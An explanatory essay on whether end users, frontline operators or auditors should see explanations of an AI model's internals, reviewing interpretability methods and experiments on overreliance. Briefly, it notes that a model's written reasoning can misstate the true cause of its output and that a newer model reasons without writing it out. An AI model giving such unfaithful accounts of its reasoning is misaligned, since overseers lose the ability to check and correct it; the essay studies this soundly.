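# Who Should See Explanations of an AI Model's Internal Mechanisms: End Users, Frontline Operators or Auditors

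## What an internal-mechanism explanation is and who might read it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure that sets the weights, but they do not write the rules the finished network follows, and reading the weights one by one reveals very little. Interpretability research studies what networks have learned and why they produce their outputs. Some of its methods only compare inputs with outputs, while others examine the weights or the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. An internal-mechanism explanation is an account of a model's behaviour based on this second kind of evidence.

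Few people outside the field have been able to use such explanations. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the methods require a deep understanding of model internals and familiarity with specialised software. But some newer tools present their findings in ordinary sentences, so it is now practical to ask whether the people who use an AI system and the staff who must accept or override its outputs should see them too, or only the specialists who investigate it.

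### One refused loan, from numbers to sentences

A bank might use a language model to assess loan applications, and the model might recommend refusing an applicant who has a steady income and has lived at three addresses in two years. The bank could show several quite different things about how the model reached that recommendation.

The rawest kind is the activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for every word or word fragment in the application. A printout for this one form would contain millions of numbers and mean nothing to the reader.

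Researchers therefore look for features, which are units or directions in the activations that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. A unit is a single neuron, or one position in the list, and a direction is a weighted combination of many positions. The field largely moved from neurons to directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, though this case against neurons has weakened. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

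A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations. Suppose the bank worries that the network has inferred that the applicant is a recent immigrant, which the form does not state. Its analysts collect activations from applications by immigrants and non-immigrants and train a probe to tell them apart. For this application the probe returns 0.91. This shows that the information is present in the activations, but the refusal may not depend on it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "mechanistic" for analysis that both engages with the internals and tests causes by intervening on them. The bank's analysts would meet that standard if they removed the "immigrant" direction from the activations, ran the application again and checked whether the recommendation changed.

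Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network that researchers train to break activations into many features, only a few of them active at once, and to rebuild the original activations from those few. For the refused loan, a reader would see a ranked list, perhaps "frequent change of address, 7.2", then "overdue payments, 3.1", then "rental agreements, 2.6". The autoencoder produces the numbers, but a person or another model writes the labels after looking at the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and the labels are not always reliable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this labelling as sometimes difficult and adds that the features can leave unpredictable gaps, so a concept that mattered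 may be missing from the list.

Researchers can also connect features into a diagram, with arrows showing which features influence which. The bank's diagram might run from the address lines on the form to "frequent change of address", then to "unreliable borrower" and "refuse", among many other nodes. Such diagrams can be very good evidence. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024), a philosophy paper, describes how Chris Olah and colleagues traced the part of an image classifier that detects curves. That part spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, which the diagram simplifies to line detectors combining into curve detectors. The team tested the neurons on artificial curves of different colours and fills. One member then followed the diagram to set the weights of a new network by hand, and its responses closely resembled those of the original.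 Few explanations are tested so severely, and this one took experts a lot of work on one small part of one model.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turn activations into sentences. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, takes an activation and writes a short text about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the reasoning that a text which allows a good reconstruction must carry much of the same information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result as

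1 − (mean squared reconstruction error ÷ variance of the activations),

so that 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their systems reach 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this objective directly rewards true or even readable sentences. Readability comes largely from a first round of training on text summaries and from a penalty for drifting too far.

For the refused loan, the explanation might read: "Application from a tenant with a past eviction; refusal likely because of unstable housing," even though the form mentions no eviction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar errors, in which an explanation gets the theme right but a detail wrong. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, it might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), notes that anyone can catch an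 invented detail by checking the original text, but that claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify. The applicant would spot the false eviction at once, but she would have no way to check whether unstable housing was behind the refusal. Anthropic's researchers read these explanations for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods before trusting them fully.

Other tools describe activations in fewer words. Activation oracles are models that answer questions about an activation, so an analyst could ask one whether the activation represents the applicant's nationality. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe and improve the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. For the loan, the lens might output "moving", "risk" and "decline".

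### Saliency maps, reasoning text and faithfulness

Two other kinds of explanation look similar to a lay reader. The first is a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output. On the loan form, it would shade the address lines. That is useful, but it doesn't show what the network did with them. The network might have counted the applicant's moves, or guessed the applicant's ethnicity from the neighbourhoods. Kästner and Crook give a real example. CLIP, an image model, would classify an apple as a phone if somebody stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A map that highlights the label locates the problem but doesn't explain why a written word should outweigh a visible apple. Researchers traced the mistake to neurons inside the model that respond to both a thing and its written name, and knowing this made the mistake easy to predict.

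Reasoning text is the step-by-step text a language model writes before or alongside its answer. The bank's model might write that the applicant's debts are high for her income. This would be the easiest explanation to give a customer, but it could be wrong about the cause, because the model can write that sentence even when her address history caused the refusal. Reasoning text can also leave things out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

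Internal tools are not always better than asking a model to explain itself. *Pando* (2026) tested them on models with a planted decision rule, so the researchers knew which fields and thresholds determined each output. When a model explained itself faithfully, asking it worked at least as well as any internal method. When its explanation was missing or misleading, methods that trace an output back through the network's gradients raised accuracy on unseen cases by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit diagrams helped little. A bank would therefore have little reason to examine a model's internals if it knew the model's explanations were faithful, but that is hard to know without examining the internals.

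Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards that people often confuse. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. The rule "refuse anyone with three addresses in two years" might reproduce all of the bank's refusals without being explanatorily faithful, if the network uses neighbourhoods and frequent movers happen to live in certain ones. The rule would stop matching the network's decisions if the bank opened a branch in a city where that pattern didn't hold.

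### Three readers and the decisions they face

The applicant is an end user, a person who uses an AI system's output for her own purposes. She has to decide whether to accept the refusal as a sound judgement of her finances and change her plans, or to contest it and try elsewhere.

A loan officer at the bank is a frontline operator. The officer receives recommendations all day and must accept each one, override it or escalate it to a senior colleague, often within minutes.

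An auditor, who may work for the developer or independently, investigates the model itself and decides whether to release, restrict or repair it. She may have weeks to do this, with access to the model's weights and thousands of altered applications to test it on. She is interested in a single refusal mainly because it could be part of a pattern.

If the applicant, the officer and the auditor all learn that frequent changes of address pushed the model towards refusal, each will have a different question. The applicant wants to know whether she can do anything about it, and perhaps a letter showing that her employer moved her would help. The officer wants to know whether address history should count in this case. The auditor wants to know whether it acts as a proxy for ethnicity across the whole loan book. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for organising explanation methods, makes similar distinctions: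 a developer inspects data or model structure, a domain expert asks whether a prediction fits domain knowledge, and an affected person asks why the outcome occurred or what could change it. *XABPs* (2025), on automated business processes, gives a customer making an application simple explanations focused on the outcome, and gives auditors audit trails that establish traceability and legality.

Kästner and Crook explain these differences philosophically. They define opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system relevant to somebody's goals. A system is therefore opaque only to a particular person, with particular interests, at a particular time, and the information that removes opacity for the auditor may not remove it for the applicant. They nonetheless criticize research that only matches methods to audiences one context at a time, because a collection of answers to narrow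 questions does not add up to an understanding of how the whole system works. Safety requires that understanding because someone has to anticipate what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value by how much it could improve the decision it supports. In one example, which involves an auditor's decision, researchers trained two models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. They then calculated how much lists of sparse autoencoder features could help someone identify which model had been trained on the toxic comments. The calculated value rose as the list grew from one feature to three, then levelled off. This value is the most a reader could gain from the explanation, and a real reader may gain less.

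### Three positions on who should see them

One view is that everyone should see these explanations. People have a stake in decisions about themselves, and they know things that no specialist does, such as why they moved house before applying for a loan. Wide access also helps errors reach the people who can fix them. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a clinician whose complaints about unreliable explanations alert engineers to a failure. And if only the developer and its chosen auditors can look, everyone else has to trust their account. Anthropic has already released natural language autoencoders for several open models, with a public demonstration, so the problem of access to the tools is partly solved. The weakness of this view is that untrained readers may believe a fluent explanation that is false.

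The opposite view is that only auditors should see internal-mechanism explanations. Anthropic itself describes the outputs of sparse autoencoders and related diagrams as "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret". An auditor can repeat a measurement, intervene on the model or try a second method, while a customer can't do any of these and an officer with a queue doesn't have time. Laypeople also may not need the details. Kästner and Crook observe that laypeople's trust in technology often rests on a belief that someone understands it deeply, and gaining that understanding takes expertise, money and time. On this view, the applicant benefits from the audit as a passenger benefits from an aircraft inspection. But the officer can't learn from an audit which of today's forty recommendations is wrong, and if only auditors see the explanations, public trust is justified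 only to the extent that the auditors are independent.

A middle position is for specialists to translate explanations for other readers. Orgad and colleagues write that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and she cannot learn this from a list of active pixels. They call translation into such concepts a critical bottleneck and hope to automate it. They would give end users a high-level rationale in human terms, policymakers and auditors summaries of the whole system, and developers analysis detailed enough to change the model. An auditor who has to repair a model as well as judge it would need both the summaries and the detailed analysis. Translation also carries a risk, because every simplification can lose a caveat, and Orgad and colleagues stress that how understandable an explanation is does not depend on how faithful it is. For example,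 "Refused because of unstable housing" is clearer than a feature list with scores and a warning about coverage, but it also sounds far more certain.

Some of this dispute is about rights and power, which no experiment will settle. But much of it is about the factual question of whether a given explanation helps a given reader tell right outputs from wrong ones. Orgad and colleagues note earlier evidence that explanations do not reliably improve performance, and averages can overstate how much they help.

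### How a higher score can hide weaker oversight

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and is measured as the share of wrong advice a person accepts. Underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice.

In an invented example, a person decides 100 cases with advice from an AI. Each case has two possible answers, so she is right whenever she rejects wrong advice. Without an explanation, she accepts 75% of the AI's right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. With an explanation, those rates rise to 90% and 70%. Several online experiments have also found that explanations make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. The number of cases she gets right depends on how often the AI is right.

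| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 80 times, no explanation | 80 × 0.75 = 60 | 20 × 0.60 = 12 | 72 |
| AI right 80 times, explanation | 80 × 0.90 = 72 | 20 × 0.30 = 6 | 78 |
| AI right 40 times, no explanation | 40 × 0.75 = 30 | 60 × 0.60 = 36 | 66 |
| AI right 40 times, explanation | 40 × 0.90 = 36 | 60 × 0.30 = 18 | 54 |

The same explanation affects the same person in the same way in both settings, but it adds 6 correct decisions in one and removes 12 in the other. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the number of correct decisions per 100 cases changes by 15p − 30(1 − p), or 45p − 30. The change is positive only when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

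Even the good result is suspect. When the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, the person used to catch 12 of its 20 errors and now catches 6. She has become worse at telling right advice from wrong, and the gap between how often she accepts each has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 20. Her score rose because she defers more to an AI that is usually right. If she had accepted all its advice, she would have scored 80, higher than either of her actual scores. Deferring more raises average accuracy whenever the AI is good, but a loan officer's job is to catch the cases where it is wrong.

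The average also weights all mistakes equally. With the explanation, she wrongly rejected 8 pieces of good advice instead of 20, but wrongly accepted 14 pieces of bad advice instead of 8. If accepting bad advice does more than twice the harm of rejecting good advice, the explanation has made matters worse even with the AI right 80% of the time. A bank that measured its officers in a good year would see only the rise from 72 to 78. It would discover the results in the other half of the table only when the economy changed and the model began to fail on applications unlike those it had trained on.

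An auditor's errors should be counted differently from an officer's, because she makes one decision about the model while the officer makes thousands about its outputs. If a plausible explanation persuades her to pass a flawed model, her mistake affects every officer and applicant who later deals with it.

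## Online experiments on explanations and acceptance of wrong advice

Researchers have run many online experiments on whether explanations help people reject wrong AI advice. They usually pay members of the public a few dollars to make a series of decisions with known answers. Participants get AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and some of them also see an explanation. Nearly all of these explanations come from comparing a model's inputs with its outputs, or from a person who wrote them for the experiment, so the results bear only indirectly on explanations of a model's internal mechanisms. They are still good evidence of how untrained readers respond to advice that comes with a reason.

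In early experiments, people made more accurate decisions when they saw explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those experiments was much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. The people who had help would have scored higher just by deferring to the AI more often.

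Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, where the AI was right 65% of the time. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and kept about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a saliency map that highlighted words. No automatic method produced reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments, including arguments for wrong answers.

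On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI could do alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two. But on beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as in the invented example of 100 cases.

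The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw highlights were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on this task. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may have come to trust the AI less.

Highlights chosen by a person were no more helpful than highlights chosen by software. The researchers also tried showing the case for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. They still liked this version, so a company that relied on a user survey would have concluded that the explanations worked. On the beer reviews, 70% of the people who got it with human-chosen highlights called the AI's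 help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

### Showing people a simple model's workings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) did show some people the inside of a model. Its 3,800 participants estimated what apartments in New York City had sold for, with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants saw only the predicted price. Others also saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This is about as good as an explanation of a model's internal mechanisms can be, because the weights are the whole model.

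People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only a larger model's predictions followed that one, even though the two-feature model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers then tested whether people would notice a mistake by the model. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who had seen the weights stayed closer to the model's price than people who hadn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model came closest to the true price, people who saw only the prediction did worse, and people who also saw the weights did worst. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

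Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from how odd the apartment was. In their fourth experiment, some participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the weights did worse than those who didn't when there was no message, but the groups did not differ significantly when the message was shown.

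The researchers used the model's weights to find a fault in it, which is an auditor's job. They saw that $350,000 per bathroom would produce absurd prices for small apartments with many bathrooms, and they built their test cases from that observation. Seeing the same weights made it harder for participants to notice the fault in a particular case. Participants could in principle have reasoned as the researchers did, but they had a dozen apartments to price for a flat fee, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model.

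Larger models are much harder to follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what some simple models would output, and accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. Nobody can trace a language model by hand, so its users would have to read a summary and trust the person or system that produced it.

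### When an explanation is worth checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice, though often an unconscious one. A person can accept the AI's advice, which takes no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer. The choice depends on the effort involved and on how much the person values a right answer. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. The researchers think earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

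The experiments used mazes with four possible exits, and participants had to pick the one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Across five studies, 731 people took part.

Study 1 varied the size of the maze. Among people who saw no explanation, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the small or medium ones. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes too.

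In Study 2, some participants got written directions ("left, up, right") instead of the highlighted path. They accepted more wrong advice than those who saw the path, and about as much as those who got no explanation. Study 3 instead made the errors as obvious as possible. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it and the study was exploratory.

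In Study 4, people accepted wrong advice less often when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. Study 5 measured how much participants valued the explanations. They chose between a maze with advice only, worth 100 credits, and a maze with an explanation, worth fewer. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the point where the participant had no preference between the two. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

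One weakness of the theory is that it can explain almost any disappointing result after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal's review task may have been too easy for explanations to help, and that the arguments for the logic questions may have been too complicated. Both could be true, but because the theory allows for both, it needs a measure of effort taken in advance, and Study 5 is a step towards one.

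In an invented example of this trade-off, an AI's advice is wrong 20% of the time, accepting a wrong answer costs the user $10, and her time is worth 30 cents a minute. If she accepts everything, she loses an average of $2 per decision. If she checks properly, she catches 90% of the errors and never rejects correct advice, so the errors she misses cost her an average of 20 cents per decision (0.20 × 0.10 × $10).

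| What the user does | Time | Average cost if an error costs $10 | Average cost if an error costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the advice | none | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Solves the task alone | 10 minutes | $3.00 + $0.20 = $3.20 | $3.00 + $1.00 = $4.00 |
| Checks an explanation that is hard to follow | 7 minutes | $2.10 + $0.20 = $2.30 | $2.10 + $1.00 = $3.10 |
| Checks an explanation that is easy to follow | 1 minute | $0.30 + $0.20 = $0.50 | $0.30 + $1.00 = $1.30 |
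| Reads a feature list she cannot check | 20 seconds | $0.10 + $2.00 = $2.10 | $0.10 + $10.00 = $10.10 |

When an error costs $10, the hard explanation isn't worth her time and she does better to accept the advice. The easy one is well worth it. When an error costs $50, either kind of checking pays. In general, checking pays when

cost of checking < chance the AI is wrong × share of errors caught × cost of an error.

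The last row is for a list of features and scores like the one for the refused loan. A lay reader can get through it in seconds, but she can't tell from it whether the applicant would have repaid or whether the labels are accurate. The share of errors she catches is zero, so the right-hand side is zero too, however much is at stake. Offering her more money to be careful, which worked in the mazes, wouldn't help. The list could also leave her worse off. With $50 at stake, she would do better to solve the task herself at a cost of $4. If the list reassures her enough that she doesn't, she loses about $6.

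A lay reader could catch a problem in one case, if the list included "foreign nationality", because she would know at once that the bank shouldn't be using it. This is a good argument for showing her the list, although the absence of such a label would prove little, since these lists can miss concepts that mattered.

The mazes also differ from most real uses of AI because the explanation can prove that the answer is right. If a path reaches an exit without crossing a wall, the exit is correct no matter how the AI found it, so the user can check the answer without knowing anything about the AI. A faithful account of a model's internals tells her what caused the answer, but a model can reach a wrong answer for reasons that sound sensible. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they made their explanations perfect on purpose, and that the highlights used in ordinary image and text tasks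 give only incomplete information about a model. Their results therefore support explanations that let a user verify an answer, but such explanations need not come from inside the model.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

A wrong explanation can also do harm when the advice is right, because people may learn from it. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked alone. The other three received advice that was always right from OpenAI's GPT-4o, with either no explanation, a correct one, or a wrong one that cited features of a different style. After 12 buildings, everyone classified six new ones without AI. Participants then described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions.

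| Help received | Correct with the AI | Correct after its removal | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

After the AI was removed, people who had read wrong explanations scored 9 points lower than people who had read correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The corrected p-value was 0.085, which is below their threshold of 0.1 but above the more usual 0.05. People who had read wrong explanations did not score significantly lower than people who had received only advice, and they scored 12 points higher than people who had never had help. So the lasting harm in this test was that people learned less than they would have from correct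 explanations.

More worryingly, people who had read wrong explanations described the architectural styles significantly less well than people who had received advice with no explanation.

Explanations of internal mechanisms can fail in the same way, for example when a natural language autoencoder invents a detail. A loan officer might read hundreds of such explanations a week, most of them attached to sound recommendations. If some of the explanations were wrong, she could gradually form false beliefs about which borrowers are risky. Her bank wouldn't detect this by counting how often she accepted wrong advice.

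### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have tried richer explanations, including ones that people can question. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, gave 306 people ten loan applications each. For each application, participants decided whether the applicant was creditworthy, saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decision. Some participants got no explanation. Others could explore five kinds of explanation, either on a dashboard or through a chat. In one version of the chat, a language model answered their questions.

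When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their right answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard and 11% for those with the language model. Explanations also helped some people correct their own mistakes. When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched 35% of the time without explanations and 60% of the time with a simpler, scripted chat. These effects roughly cancelled out. Average accuracy was between 62% and 67% in every group, with no significant differences, and every group would have done better by copying the AI.

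Lack of effort probably doesn't explain these results. People who talked to the language model spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for people without explanations. They were still the least likely to resist wrong advice, and they had the least accurate idea of which features mattered to the AI. He and colleagues think the interfaces gave people an illusion of understanding. Another possible reason, based on the cost model, is that asking why the AI reached its answer told participants very little about whether the applicant would repay. The researchers added the language model version after registering their plans, so its results deserve a little more caution than the rest.

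Other participants barely look at explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted which university students would drop out. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. Spillner and colleagues admit this test wasn't well designed, partly because it came in the easiest case, where every participant already agreed with the AI. People spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save effort, but someone who makes the same mistake as the AI will probably not read the explanation that could have exposed it.

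Some results favour explanations. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw "interval counterfactuals", which give the ranges of feature values that would have changed the AI's prediction for a house. This group's estimates were significantly closer to the true prices than those of people who saw no explanations. Scores for the importance of each feature, and counterfactuals that gave single values instead of ranges, did not significantly improve estimates.

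People who saw the ranges also let the AI decide more often, which was reasonable because its estimates tended to be better than theirs. But Röber and colleagues report how much people relied on the AI overall, without separating its good predictions from its bad ones. Participants' better estimates could therefore come from deferring to the AI more often. The ranges didn't make people significantly better at predicting what the AI would say about a new house, which is some evidence that they hadn't learned how it worked.

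Literature reviews are less encouraging. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, examined 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times. They list explanations based on features or similar examples as having no effect, and methods that make people think harder or give them a second opinion as helpful. Their review sorts findings without pooling the data, and 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. One would expect an average near zero if gains on right advice often cancel losses on wrong advice, as they did for Bansal's participants.

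### Thinking first, and warnings about error

If ordinary explanations don't reduce overreliance, designers can try to change how people approach the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of forcing people to think, such as making them decide before seeing the AI's answer or making them wait for it. As Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the results, participants accepted both wrong and correct advice less often. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to adopt those designs.

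Deciding first seems to help more on some tasks than on others. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's third experiment, participants priced all the apartments before they encountered the model, and those who then saw its weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. In He's study, participants also decided first, but most of those who saw explanations still abandoned right answers. A likely reason is that anyone who looks carefully can tell that an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom is odd, while a layperson rarely has much reason to trust her own judgement of a loan application.

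Warning people that an AI makes mistakes is simpler than forcing them to think. Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to classify invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about all ten samples of one kind. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and told a third nothing. On the ten misleading samples, the error rate was 13% in the group told 20% were wrong, 20% in the group told 80% were correct, and 29% in the group told nothing. The warned students did no worse when the AI was right, so the warning didn't have the drawback that forced thinking had. The difference between the "20% wrong" group and the group told nothing was statistically clear only in the later half of the misleading samples, and the two wordings didn't differ significantly.

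The students who had been told nothing estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true rate of 17% than the other two groups' estimates, but they followed the bad advice most often. Knowing an AI's error rate is evidently not enough for people to recognize its individual errors. In a later experiment, Vicente and Matute found that on a task most people could do well alone, those who had the AI and a general warning still made more errors than those who worked without AI.

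The message in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's fourth experiment was more specific, because it appeared only with the unusual apartments and told people what to look at. The researchers suggest training a second model to detect such cases. A probe or another reading of a model's internals could also detect them, and the user would need to see only the alert, not the features that triggered it.

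## Clinicians shown explanations for wrong diagnoses

Most people in the online experiments knew little about the task, so they had little basis for rejecting a recommendation. Clinicians know much more. When an AI model flags pneumonia, a doctor can check the X-ray, the blood results and the patient, and knows which signs should count. If explanations help any frontline operator catch wrong advice, they should help clinicians, and regulators have hoped that they would. The University of Michigan article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes guidance in which the US Food and Drug Administration asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians could review it.

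### A biased model with a visible fault

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this hope on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

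Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate standard model, and for the other three they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. The explanation was a saliency map laid over the X-ray in colour.

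Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help raised or lowered that figure.

| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, accuracy was 2.3 points higher when clinicians saw explanations (the figures in the table are rounded), but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial could have missed a benefit of a few points. Even a benefit of 7 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

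Lay participants often accepted more wrong advice when they saw explanations, while these clinicians did not do noticeably worse with them, whichever model they used. But the explanations did not undo most of the damage from a bad model.

This is surprising because the fault was visible in the explanations. The University of Michigan reproduces one of the X-rays, from a patient who did not have pneumonia. The researchers had trained the model used for this X-ray to estimate age, but presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The map therefore highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, that the team had considered these explanations obvious because the model was "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the illness.

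### Why the clinicians did not recover

One possible reason is a lack of training. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. A doctor who doesn't know that a model can learn a patient's age in place of the disease has little reason to treat a brightly coloured collarbone as a warning. The researchers also thought that clinicians might need more practice with explanations. Each participant saw at most six of these maps, which is not many for learning what a normal one looks like.

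Training alone may not be enough, though. Vicente and Matute, whose warnings reduced errors among students, note that in several earlier studies people who learned about AI errors did not necessarily follow wrong advice less often. Long experience of the medical task also gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

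The format of the explanation is probably a bigger part of the problem. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes an "interpretability gap" in saliency maps, which show where a model found something important but not what it found. If a doctor sees a genuine sign of disease in the coloured area, she will assume that the model used it, though she can't be sure. If she sees only a coloured collarbone, the map could be imprecise, the model could have picked up something subtle, or the model could be broken. She should ignore the prediction only in the last case, but she can't tell from the map which case applies. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

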